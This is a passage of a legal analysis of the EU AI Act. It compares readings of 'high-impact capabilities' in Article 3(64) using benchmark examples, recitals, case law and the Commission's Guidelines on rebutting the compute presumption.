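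A supporter of the single-capability reading could avoid this by arguing that matching any one of the most advanced models in one domain is enough, since the definition refers to "models" in the plural. The all-rounder would then qualify, because its 89 in coding exceeds Leader B's 80. But so would a model that matched Leader B's 80 in coding and scored almost nothing elsewhere. That standard seems too low for a class the Act describes by reference to the most advanced models.

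The modality-by-modality test has some basis in Annex XIII(d), where the criteria include state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities "for each modality". Article 3(64) itself does not mention modalities and refers to one group of leading models. Ukrow presents the Annex XIII criteria as a way to decide whether capabilities are high-impact, which would bring those thresholds into the definition. This goes slightly further than the text, because the annex's title concerns designation. However, the annex uses the defined term "high-impact capabilities", and it would be strange if the term meant something different there.

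### Choosing the most advanced models

All of these tests require first identifying the most advanced models. The definition does not specify how many models to include or how to rank them, and it does not list them, yet the choice of models affects the result.

Suppose the regulator in the example adds the coding specialist to the reference group A because it has the best coding score. The value of f_d for coding rises from 90 to 92. Leader A scores 90 in coding, so it no longer has the best score in any domain and fails the some-domain test. One of the two best all-round models would then have no high-impact capabilities, which is hard to accept.

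More generally, a larger group can only raise f_d, so it can only make the some-domain and every-domain tests harder. It can make the one-leader test easier, but not harder, because each added member is another model that a new model could match, and the added members will tend to be weaker than the original leaders. A provider that wants to stay out of the class would therefore argue for a large group under the some-domain test and a small group under the one-leader test.

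In Article 3(64), "most advanced" describes whole models, so the regulator must judge models as a whole, and a lead in one field is poor evidence for that judgement. In practice it will have to use some overall ranking, such as a general leaderboard or perhaps an expert consensus. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes deriving a few capability measures from many benchmarks, which could produce such a ranking.

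This gives the overall-score reading an advantage. A regulator that has identified the most advanced models by ranking their overall ability can easily use the same ranking to assess a new model. It would be slightly odd, but not contradictory, to choose those models for their general strength and then find that a new model has high-impact capabilities because it matches them in one domain. A music school might likewise choose its teachers for all-round musicianship and still give a prize to any pupil who plays the violin as well as they do.

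### Two current leaders

The problem with the every-domain test also arises with real scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both among the most advanced general-purpose models in September 2026. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that month, OpenAI reported that, with tools, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions from many subjects. OpenAI had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, so its report that its own model scored lower is fairly credible.

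The models rank differently on open problems in mathematics. Also in September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* how models performed on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Under a fixed budget, Astra solved two and Fable 5.1 solved none. Two problems are a small sample, and a different budget might have changed the result. But the definition refers to recorded capabilities, and these are the recorded scores.

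If these two models form the reference group and the exam and the Erdős problems are the domains, f_d is 65.0% for the exam and two solved problems for the Erdős test. Fable 5.1 falls below f_d on the Erdős problems and Astra falls below it on the exam, so both fail the every-domain test. Neither would then have high-impact capabilities, even though they are the models that set the standard. Article 3(64) therefore cannot mean the every-domain test.

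Reading "match" to include near misses would save the test only if the tolerance were wide enough to admit models well behind both Astra and Fable 5.1. The tolerance would have to be almost eight percentage points to help Astra, and Fable 5.1's zero would have to count as a match for Astra's two. Adding more tests would make the problem worse, because one model would be less likely to lead in all of them.

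The compute presumption does not make this reading workable either. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to have capabilities that, on this reading, perhaps no model has, and the presumption would then have no connection with the facts it is supposed to indicate.

Both models pass the one-leader test, because each equals itself in both domains. Counting this as a pass is reasonable, since any sensible test should confirm that the leading models qualify. The test is harsher on a newcomer. A model that scored 60% on the exam and solved one Erdős problem would be between the two leaders on both measures, but it would fail because it is behind Fable 5.1 on the exam and behind Astra on the problems. The all-rounder in the table fails for the same reason, and it is hard to see why being consistently close to the best should exempt a model from the heavier duties.

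Both leaders also pass the some-domain test, since each is best at something. On the weighted-total test, their order depends on how much a solved Erdős problem is worth. Astra scored 7.8 percentage points lower on the exam but solved two more problems, so it ranks higher if each problem is worth more than 3.9 points. Someone who considers solving an open problem a remarkable achievement would set the value much higher, but someone who thinks few users will ever need that ability might not. Article 3(64) doesn't specify the weights, although both models would qualify under any weights if T were set at the lower of their totals.

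### What counts as one capability?

The some-domain test avoids weights, but its main weakness is that it needs a list of domains. For example, a developer might train a small general-purpose model intensively to convert old business software from the programming language COBOL into Java. The model might get the top score on a benchmark of 200 such conversions, partly because the leading developers have not trained for them. It might still be years behind the leading models in everything else, including other kinds of programming. This model would pass the test if COBOL conversion counts as a domain, but fail if the relevant domain is coding.

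Every extra domain gives a weak model another chance to pass the some-domain test. Suppose a small model has a 1% chance of equalling the best leading model in any given domain, and that the chances are independent. With ten domains, it has about a 10% chance of passing. With 300 domains, the length of the shorter occupational list that Uuk and colleagues considered, the chance is about 95%. With the 19,500 entries on their longer list, it is practically certain to pass. Real abilities are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but the direction is clear. Finer division makes the every-domain test harder to pass. A model with a 95% chance of equalling the best in each domain would pass about 60% of the time with ten domains and almost never with 300.

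Even a single task can produce several scores. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes HELM, an evaluation framework for language models that measures accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Small models are often efficient because they lack the size that makes the leading models powerful. If efficiency counted as a capability, a small and otherwise unremarkable model could therefore be at the frontier.

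The wording partly protects the single-capability reading from results like these. Article 3(63) refers to "tasks", while Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities", and a capability is presumably more general, an ability that a model uses in many tasks. Annex XIII(e) supports this distinction, since it lists the number of tasks a model can perform without additional training among the factors for evaluating its capabilities. So the top score on one benchmark may be evidence of a capability without being one. The COBOL model has proved good at a task, but its developer could reasonably deny that this is a capability of the kind the leading models have.

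A court could also treat the name "high-impact capabilities" as a hint that trivial skills do not count, even though Article 3(64) measures only the level of a capability, not its consequences. The French wording, "à fort impact", gives the same hint. This reading would exclude COBOL conversion and perhaps Maltese translation, but could still include coding or biology. It would also require the regulator to decide which fields have a high impact, which the definition does not ask for.

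With these limits, the some-domain test becomes much more plausible. A regulator could use a short list of broad capabilities and require a model to match the leading models in at least one. But Article 3(64) contains no such list, so the Commission would have to justify its choice of capabilities on other grounds. A provider just outside the class could always complain that a slightly different list would have changed the result for its competitors.

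The result of the weighted-total test can also depend on how finely the regulator divides the domains. If every domain in the table has the same weight, the coding specialist averages about 61 and Leader A averages 80. If the regulator splits coding into five tasks with the same scores as before and gives each the full weight of a domain, the averages rise to about 79 and 86. With more than thirty coding tasks, the specialist overtakes Leader A. The regulator can prevent this by dividing the original weight of coding among the tasks, so that the split doesn't change the averages. The some-domain test has no similar correction, because one success is enough however small the domain is.

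The modality-by-modality test reduces the problem by limiting the list to a few kinds of input and output, such as text, images, video and biological sequences. But code is a form of text, so a model specialised in coding would be compared with every leading language model across all the uses of text, and the regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give coding.

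## Which reading fits the recitals and the purpose of the Act?

The wording of Article 3(64) rules out the every-domain test but allows several other readings. A court choosing between them would consider the Act's purpose. Much of the evidence of that purpose is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the first article where the legislators give their reasons.

Recitals help courts to interpret an article, but they cannot override it. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), a German company had received a refund for exporting cheese to Yugoslavia. The customs office demanded the money back because the cheese was for processing, and according to a recital the refund rates were for cheese that people would eat directly. The European Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot be relied on to depart from a law's actual provisions, or to interpret them in a way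 clearly contrary to their wording. The exporter could therefore still qualify for the refund if the cheese fitted one of the regulation's product codes. The Court had stated the same rule in *Case C-162/97*, an earlier case about cattle breeding.

The recitals of the AI Act can justify choosing one reading of Article 3(64) over another when its wording permits both, but they cannot add a condition that the articles exclude.

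### Strong predictors of generality

Under recital 111 of the Act, thresholds and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". This is the clearest support in the recitals for requiring breadth. A protein design test can show that a model is good at designing proteins, but it shows little about how general the model is. If leading in one domain were enough, there would be little reason to want predictors of generality.

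Supporters of the single-capability reading can reply that Article 3(63) already requires generality, and that the recital only asks for tools that help confirm it. But the recital's sentence is about the "assessment of high-impact capabilities", and a regulator makes that assessment only after finding that a model is general-purpose. Predicting generality at that stage is useful mainly if the degree of generality still matters.

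A stronger argument for the single-domain reading is that Recital 111 describes the tools for assessing a model but not the test it must meet. A regulator could use twenty benchmarks, each for a different field, that together predict generality very well, and still treat the top score on any one of them as sufficient, because the recital does not specify how to combine the results. This is a fair point, but a regulator interested only in the best single result would have no use for what the whole set predicts. The recital's wording therefore favours breadth, though it does not settle the question.

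### Models without a fixed use

Most duties elsewhere in the Act depend on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk because employers use it to decide whom to hire. A general-purpose model has no such fixed use, and nobody can list in advance the products that other companies will build on it, so someone has to examine the model itself. *Recital 114*, a page in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, gives the corresponding reason for the extra duties: providers should evaluate their models, particularly before first placing them on the market, to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

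This rationale applies best to models that are very good at many things, because the uses of a specialist model are more predictable. People will use a coding model, for example, to write and repair software, and the companies that build it into products can assess most of those uses themselves.

The Act regulates general-purpose models partly because their uses are hard to predict. The many specialist models whose predictable uses are harmless can therefore reasonably be left out. But predictability is a poor reason to leave out a specialist model whose predictable use is dangerous, because a use can be easy to foresee and still hard to control. For example, criminals will predictably use a model that finds software flaws to break into computers. The Act's product rules will not stop them, because they will ignore requirements such as conformity assessments, and the provider may be the only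 one who can test and restrict the model beforehand.

### The burden on small developers

Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, requires that a burden go no further than necessary to achieve its aim. On the single-capability reading, the developer of the small model that leads in Maltese translation would have to meet all the duties in Article 55, from adversarial testing to protecting the model's hardware. It is hard to see what public danger these duties would reduce.

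Legal certainty, another general principle, means that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. On the single-capability reading, a developer would have to compare its model with the leading models in every field that might count. This would be harder still because, according to Recital 111, people may understand a model's "full range of capabilities" better only after its release. Suppose a user finds in October that a model released in March outperforms the leading models at something its developer never tested. That one discovery could put the model in the class on the single-capability reading, but it would rarely change the total enough to do so on the overall-score reading.

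The Commission has reduced the problem in two ways. It says in footnotes to the Guidelines that, until it adopts further thresholds or benchmarks, a provider has to notify only if it trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP or modifies, by more than a set amount, a model that already has high-impact capabilities. On that view, the developer of the Maltese model would not have to notify anyone. The Commission also says in its answers to common questions that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Many small specialists start from another company's model and will stay well below that.

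Neither measure removes the uncertainty. A court might not accept the first because it is narrower than Article 52(1), which attaches the duty to the condition in Article 51(1)(a), not to compute. The Guidelines also state that a provider must comply with the relevant obligations from the moment its model meets either condition in Article 51(1). A small developer could therefore owe the duties in Article 55 even if the event that is supposed to alert it and the Commission never occurs.

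Supporters of the single-capability reading can point out that EU courts accept heavy duties to prevent systemic risk. Amazon failed to overturn its designation as a very large online platform, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025). It was designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because it had more than 45 million users in the Union. The judges accepted that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business but found the interference justified and proportionate (Tar, *Amazon must follow DSA's toughest obligations, EU judges rule*, 2025). Amazon intended to appeal (AFP, *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025).

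The analogy is limited because Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world and can count its users, while the Maltese developer is small and cannot easily tell whether it meets the test. The judgment supports a clear numerical threshold more than it supports an open comparison in every field. Proportionality and legal certainty both favour breadth, but the advantage would be much smaller if the alternative were a single-capability test with a short published list of capabilities.

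### Harms that need only one kind of ability

The argument that a single capability is enough draws on the risks listed in *Recital 110*. These include offensive cyber capabilities, such as discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as lowering the barriers to developing a weapon. A model could contribute to either without being good at much else. For example, a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software could endanger the hospital even if it is bad at law.

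Under the overall-score reading, the weakness in law counts as if it made the hospital safer. The coding specialist in the earlier table scored 92 in coding and 182 in total, against a threshold of 240. A perfect 100 in coding would raise its total only to 190. A developer could therefore improve its model's most dangerous ability as far as the scale allows and stay out of the class because the model was still weak in science and law.

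One answer is that serious harm usually takes several abilities. An AI agent attacking a company might have to plan over many steps, operate unfamiliar tools and write convincing messages to employees, as well as exploit a flaw. Recital 110 lists autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence risk. But this answer works best for a model acting alone. A human attacker can do the planning and write the messages, and needs the model only for the part beyond human skill or patience.

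Many of the other harms in recital 110, such as the disruption of critical sectors, threats to democratic processes, and discrimination, have no obvious connection with one ability. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks discussed in 86 academic papers into 13 categories. Two of these, security and warfare, could plausibly come from a model with one outstanding ability. Economic disruption and the concentration of power seem more likely to come from models that are good at many jobs or that very many people use. Environmental harm has little to do with a model's abilities. The review also found that systemic risks rarely have a single source. But Uuk and colleagues catalogued the literature without judging how plausible each risk is, so the number of categories on each side is poor evidence of where most of the danger lies.

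Supporters of a breadth requirement can also accept that their test misses a dangerous model specialised in one domain, and leave it to the Commission to designate that model. Recital 111 describes designation as complementing the system, which fits this view. The weakness is delay, because high-impact capabilities trigger the duties automatically, while designation requires the Commission to know about the model and decide to act.

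The single-capability reading would also miss some dangerous models. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) criticise the Act for linking systemic risk to the most advanced models. They cite image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of others. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which an older model can drop out of the systemic-risk class when better ones appear, although its risks and uses have not changed. A model that is clearly second-best at breaking into computers would escape the single-capability test, however much damage it could do. Because the legislators chose a comparison with the frontier, no reading of that comparison will cover every dangerous model. The single-capability reading covers more of the dangerous specialist models, which is a real advantage, though smaller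 than its supporters might suggest.

### Risks specific to high-impact capabilities

Article 3(65) also supports the reading that a single capability is enough. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so it ties the risk to capabilities rather than to whole models. The risk of a cyberattack, for example, comes from a model's ability to attack computers and doesn't depend on its ability to write poetry. If a risk can be specific to one ability, that ability can presumably be a high-impact capability on its own.

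In the introduction to its Guidelines, the European Commission paraphrases the definition in Article 3(65) as referring to risks specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, which ties the risks to the models rather than to their capabilities. This is only a paraphrase, and the Article does not contain those words.

How much the argument proves depends on what "specific to" means. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three interpretations:

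- *Category of risk.* A kind of risk, such as support for cyberattacks, must occur only in the most advanced models. This would exclude nearly everything, because older models present the same kinds of risk.
- *Level of risk.* The probability and severity of harm, taken together, must be significantly greater with the most advanced models than with lesser ones.
- *Presence of the capability.* The risk must come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if many other models have it too. Producing text would be enough, so a much wider range of problems would count.

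They would like the law to be as open as the last interpretation, but conclude that the interpretation about level prevails. That interpretation fits both the Act's general definition of risk as probability combined with severity and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with model capabilities.

The level interpretation fits the single-capability reading fairly well. Suppose, with invented figures, that an amateur group has a 1% chance of shutting down a power grid on its own, a 2% chance with an ordinary model, and a 10% chance with the best hacking model. The increase from 2% to 10% is the risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. A specialist model that hacks as well as the leading models would produce the same increase, regardless of its ability in unrelated domains such as contract law.

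The breadth reading still has good support, however, because Article 51(1)(a) does not use the definition of systemic risk to decide which models have high-impact capabilities. Providers need that definition mainly after classification, when Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks. Regulators could classify models by overall ability, and providers could then examine hacking, biology and persuasion one at a time. Article 3(65) shows that the legislators thought about risks capability by capability, but it doesn't follow that they meant models to be classified that way.

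### Are high-impact capabilities enough for classification?

The single-capability reading would be easier to accept if leading in a harmless domain did not by itself trigger the heavier duties. Hacker and colleagues argue for a rule that would have this effect. In their view, high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient, and the model must also present a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). They accept that Article 51(1), with its compute presumption, seems at first glance to make high-impact capabilities sufficient. But they think that reading would wrongly classify a model that is among the most advanced but cannot cause systemic harm, perhaps because its guardrails are near-perfect.

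Their argument would exclude most of the models that make the single-capability reading too broad, although it is not about specialist models. The Maltese translator might have high-impact capabilities, but it would stay outside the class because its lead creates no systemic risk. The model that converts COBOL would also stay outside, unless so many banks used its conversions that one error could spread through all of them. A model that leads in attacking computers would remain in the class.

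The wording of Article 51(1) is a serious obstacle to adding a separate requirement of systemic risk. A model "shall be classified" as a systemic-risk model if it meets "any of the following conditions", and the condition in point (a) is having high-impact capabilities. If systemic risk had to be shown as well, meeting that condition would not be enough. Under Recital 111, too, a model should "be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". The same recital provides that a model exceeding the compute threshold is presumed to be a systemic-risk model, not merely to satisfy one of two requirements.

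Article 52(2) helps them more, because its exception makes the absence of systemic risk relevant to classification. But the provider has to prove that absence. If Article 51(1)(a) already required systemic risk, a model without it would not meet the requirement, and the provider would not need an exception for a model that "meets that requirement".

In its Guidelines, the European Commission follows the text of Article 51(1) and treats either condition as enough for classification. It describes models with high-impact capabilities as "typically" presenting systemic risks, with possible exceptions. It also directly rejects the guardrails example, saying that a provider cannot escape classification by pointing to mitigations because the model still poses risks that someone must keep assessing. This seems right, since a provider can weaken its guardrails after release, users may find ways around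 them, and the duties in Article 55 exist partly to check that the guardrails work.

The table compares the two rules for four invented specialists, assuming in each case that the single-capability reading is correct.

| Specialist | Article 51(1)(a) with the exception | Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best at translating into Maltese | In, unless the provider proves there is no systemic risk | Out |
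| Best at attacking computers | In | In |
| Best at attacking computers, with near-perfect guardrails | In | Out |
| Best at political persuasion, with unknown effects | In | Out until someone establishes a systemic risk |

The last row matters most in practice because evidence about large-scale harm will often be missing for new capabilities, and one purpose of the extra duties is to produce it. If the duties began only once that evidence existed, they would not cover the models people know least about. Article 51(1)(a) avoids this by classifying the model first and letting the provider prove the exception, although this puts the burden of proof on developers of harmless specialist models.

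Even that exception may be difficult for a small developer to use, because a provider presents its arguments with its notification. If the Commission is right that providers need not notify it of models below 10^25 FLOP, the developer of the Maltese model has no obvious opportunity to present its arguments. It could presumably notify voluntarily, but it would first have to realise that its model was in the class.

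### Does the capability have to be a dangerous one?

A supporter of the single-capability reading could adopt a narrower version, under which a model must match the leading models in at least one capability relevant to systemic harm. Attacking computers and designing pathogens would count, unlike translating into Maltese. General coding skill would be a borderline case, since the same knowledge can be used to repair software or to break it.

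This version answers most of the objections about burden, and it covers the specialist models whose exclusion under a breadth test would be a concern. It also gives the regulator a principled way to draw up its list of capabilities. One source could be the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance. Hacker and colleagues report that it specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. But the Code helps providers already in the class decide what to assess, and it was not written as a test for entering the class.

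The text offers only limited support for the narrower version, since Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities only by their level. Limiting the definition to capabilities that create systemic risk would also make the Act circular, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk through high-impact capabilities. A provider could not apply either definition without having applied the other.

The limit fits better into the choice of benchmarks. Under recital 111, benchmarks should predict "associated systemic risk", so the Commission could adopt tests of hacking and weapons knowledge and leave out tests of Maltese. It would then be choosing which capabilities to measure, not redefining them, so the reasoning wouldn't be circular. But under the same phrase, benchmarks should also predict generality, and a supporter of the narrower version can't rely only on the part about risk.

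The structure of the exception in Article 52(2) is better evidence. It applies "exceptionally", which makes sense only if most models with high-impact capabilities do present systemic risks. That assumption is reasonable for models that match the leaders overall, but it is probably false for models that match them in any one thing, since most of the things a model can be best at are harmless. The exception would then apply to more specialists than the rule. The assumption becomes reasonable again if only dangerous capabilities count. So the scheme of the Act fits either a breadth test or a single-capability test limited to dangerous capabilities, but it fits an unlimited single-capability test badly. Of the two that fit, the breadth test has a modest advantage because recital 111 refers to generality, while the limit to dangerous capabilities has to be inferred, as no article states it.

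## How has the Commission read the test, and how could a specialist model be excluded?

The Commission explains how it reads Article 3(64) in paragraphs 26 to 42 of the Guidelines. Most of that part is about procedure, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. But two paragraphs also show how the Commission pictures the comparison with the leading models.

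### One moving level

In paragraph 38, the European Commission says the standard for high-impact capabilities will change as models improve. It describes the standard as a "level of capabilities" and equates passing that level with being "amongst the 'most advanced models'".

The most advanced models are the standard of comparison in Article 3(64), but paragraph 38 also makes them the group that a model joins by having high-impact capabilities. This suits a comparison of whole models, since few people would call a model one of the most advanced if it writes excellent code but is years behind in science, law and languages.

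The singular "level" also supports reading the test as one of broad capability, because a single level is easiest to understand as a point on one scale. If a lead in any field were enough, there would be separate levels for coding, biology and so on, and the Commission would probably have mentioned them. In paragraph 39, it again asks whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification.

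The European Commission used similar language in its spring 2025 questions and answers, saying that the Act classifies a model if it is "one of the most advanced models" at that time or has an equivalent impact. It said that a handful of companies were developing such models, which is a plausible number of leading all-round developers but a low one if every field has its own leaders. The Commission added that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks. It gave reach, scalability and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) as examples, but did not mention outstanding ability in a single field.

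### What the Guidelines leave open

This makes the breadth reading the more natural interpretation of the Commission's view, but the evidence is indirect. Paragraph 38 is about how the standard can change over time, and the Commission may have written "level" without considering models that are strong in one field and weak in others. "Advanced" can also be relative to a field, so a supporter of the single-capability reading could argue that the best protein model is among the most advanced models for biology.

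The Guidelines make that argument slightly easier by misquoting Article 3(64). They refer to "the most advanced models", whereas the Act, which Paul, Weiss quote in full, refers to the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The shorter wording could bring narrow biology tools into the comparison group. But the Commission can't change the Act's definition through its Guidelines, and nothing suggests that it meant to.

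The Commission never discusses models with uneven profiles, meaning those that are much stronger in some domains than in others. It works through ten examples to explain which models are general-purpose, but gives none for high-impact capabilities. It does not specify which benchmarks count, how to combine them or how close a model must come to the leading models. The Joint Research Centre's studies include a proposal for a combined score, which would answer some of these questions, but the Commission has not adopted it in the Guidelines.

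The Guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. It might still find them persuasive where the Commission gives reasons, but the Commission gives no reasons on breadth.

### Capability tests in the 2025 consultation

Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* reports that, in the Commission's consultation draft, the AI Office called benchmarks "too immature" to be reliable criteria for identifying general-purpose models. The comment concerned Article 3(63), but the same difficulty arises in comparing a model with the frontier.

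During the consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025, several respondents criticised the reliance on compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, came closest to the question of breadth. It describes capability evaluations as the best measure and compute as an acceptable substitute for now, though a compute threshold can cover too many models and also miss large gains made with little compute. It proposes letting providers choose a capability test instead.

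The submission is relevant to breadth because it disputes a rule about modified models. Under the third draft of the Code of Practice, a provider that had completed the safety work for a model could avoid repeating it for a modified version. One condition was that the new version score no higher than the original on all state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capability, apart from negligible differences. The submission argues that meeting this condition in a majority of relevant categories should be enough.

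Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on code, and the new version is better only at software engineering. The company would have to repeat the work under the draft rule but not under the majority rule. The draft rule therefore treats a single capability as important in its own right, as the single-capability reading does. The majority rule would be a poor safeguard on its own, because the one improvement might be in attacking computers, but the draft's separate conditions about new risks might still cover such a model. Neither rule was meant to decide which models enter the systemic-risk class, so they are useful mainly as an analogy.

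Other respondents objected to compute without saying much about uneven models:

- BSA (2025), a software industry association, asked for a flexible, risk-based approach in place of rigid compute thresholds. This could free a harmless specialist or catch a dangerous one, depending on how the Commission measured risk.
- In AFME's *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the General Purpose AI Rules*, the financial industry association objected to compute as the sole test of whether a model is general-purpose. It accepted the proposed figure for the time being.
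- In FIZ Karlsruhe's *GPAI Consultation*, the German research institute argued that capable models can fall below the proposed threshold for general-purpose models. Its example was OpenAI's o4-mini, which it assumed to have around 8 billion parameters. The example is weak, because by the institute's own calculation the model would reach the threshold after 400 billion tokens, and developers often train small models on trillions.

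SaferAI, a civil-society group, later called for concentrating on the few leading providers. This fits a breadth test better than a single-capability test, but its proposal did not include a way to measure capability.

For now, the Commission has kept compute, rather than benchmark scores, as the trigger for notification. Benchmark scores can help to take a model out of the class when its provider contests the classification.

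### How a provider contests the presumption

Article 52(2) does not make clear whether a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can deny that the model has high-impact capabilities. In paragraph 34, the European Commission accepts that it can, which is sensible because a presumption that no provider could rebut would be a fixed rule. The Commission reasons that systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities does not present such risks.

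Under paragraph 35, the provider should submit what it knows about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. If training has not finished, the results can be forecasts, for example from smaller training runs. The Commission strongly advises adding information on anything else that may affect capabilities, such as the model's architecture and size, its training data and methods, the types of input and output it handles, and the tools it is likely to use. For a specialist model, the information on training data may be the most useful, because it can explain why a model trained with so much compute has little general ability.

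The provider must produce this evidence. Under paragraph 37, the Commission then assesses whether the arguments are sufficiently substantiated and "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Article 52 requires sufficient substantiation but does not include the word "manifestly". The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, also uses the phrase "manifestly calling into question", but under that law, arguments that meet the standard can lead to a fuller investigation. The Guidelines describe no such second stage, so the Commission seems to decide the whole case on this demanding standard.

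In practice, a provider will probably need to show that its model is far behind the leaders on general benchmarks. A gap of a few points could be due to measurement error or the choice of tests, so a provider whose model is 25 points behind has a much better case, provided that general benchmarks are the right comparison.

Under paragraph 39, the Commission still considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider should have an easier case for excluding a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than one with 10^26. Relying on compute in this way is reasonable for ordinary language models but can be misleading for specialists, since compute used mostly on code is poor evidence of ability in law. A provider can make this point because the Commission also considers how far compute indicates that the particular model is among the most advanced.

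Under paragraph 40, safeguards are no reason to exclude a model with high-impact capabilities, because someone must keep managing the risks. The Commission does not say whether this reasoning also applies to benchmark scores. A model that refuses to answer questions about viruses might score badly on a virology test even if it has the knowledge. By the same reasoning, that score should not count as evidence that the model lacks the capability. A provider that removed virology from the training data has a better argument for exclusion, because the model may never have learned it. The Commission's list of useful evidence includes data curation, which supports this distinction.

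Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The provider can also see its file, subject to confidentiality, and is entitled to reasons for the decision. The Guidelines set no deadline for the decision, and the extra duties continue while the provider waits, which could be expensive for a small company. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider, which is slightly strange when the accepted argument is that the model never had high-impact capabilities.

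### A coding model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a company has trained a model mainly on code, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and contests the presumption. It organises its benchmark results under the six categories proposed in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* and compares them with the results of two leading general-purpose models. The scores are invented for this example.

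| Category | Coding model | Leader C | Leader D |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 52 | 88 | 84 |
| Science and mathematics | 48 | 81 | 90 |
| Spatial understanding | 20 | 78 | 73 |
| Reasoning over long inputs | 71 | 80 | 86 |
| Autonomy, planning and tool use | 66 | 83 | 75 |
| Software engineering | 91 | 82 | 90 |
| Average | 58 | 82 | 83 |

The company should include the last category, because paragraph 35 asks for the information available to it about the model's capabilities, and the Commission can reverse an acceptance based on substantially incomplete or misleading information.

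| Reading | What the file shows | Does it rebut the presumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-capability | The model beats both leaders at software engineering | No |
| Single-capability, limited to dangerous capabilities | The file has no test of attacking computers | Not without more evidence |
| One-leader test | The model is behind each leader in five categories | Yes |
| Overall-score | It averages 58, against 82 and 83 | Yes |
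| Modality-by-modality | It averages 66, against 83 and 85, without spatial understanding | Yes |

On the single-capability reading, the company would instead have to argue that its model presents no systemic risk, which is hard if the model's skill at repairing software also helps people break it.

If only dangerous capabilities count, the outcome depends on evidence that the company has not submitted. A high score for writing software makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that a model can find and exploit flaws in a well-defended network, but does not show that it can. The burden of proof is on the company, so it would need to test for this ability and report the results. A poor result would then help the company more than a poor result in science.

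The modality-by-modality reading helps the company only because code counts as text. It would hurt the provider of a video model with the same compute, weak text results and a clear lead in video, because the Commission would compare that model with other video models.

If the Commission follows paragraphs 38 and 39, it will probably accept the coding company's arguments. An average score 24 points below the weaker leader's is a clear gap, and using twice the threshold amount of compute is no longer unusual. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. But the Commission could point to the score of 91 and reject the arguments without contradicting the Guidelines, which do not say that a single lead is irrelevant.

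A company whose arguments the Commission accepted would still have to notify it again if the facts behind the decision changed substantially, for instance if the company trained the same model further on science and the model's general scores rose. Under paragraph 42, the Commission could also designate the model later, even after accepting the company's arguments.

### What the Commission has decided so far

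As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a designation, a decision accepting a provider's arguments, or a delegated act changing the compute threshold or adding benchmarks. No known decision therefore shows how it would treat a model with uneven capabilities.

The submission in the German lobby register proposed that the Commission raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. The coding model would then have fallen below it, and there would have been no presumption to rebut. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had also urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. In later answers about the Act, the Commission listed the threshold among the parts it has the power to amend but did not announce a change.

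There is also no official standard for measuring capabilities. According to the European Parliament's research service, as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models.

The Commission's enforcement since August has concerned other matters. It sent providers its first formal requests for information that month, on the 24th according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) or the 29th according to *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq). One set covered safety, security and external evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq explains that such requests are for checking compliance with Articles 53 and 55. They do not settle which models are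 in the systemic-risk class, though the AI Office can run its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate. The Commission has also adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which concerns the procedure for fines.

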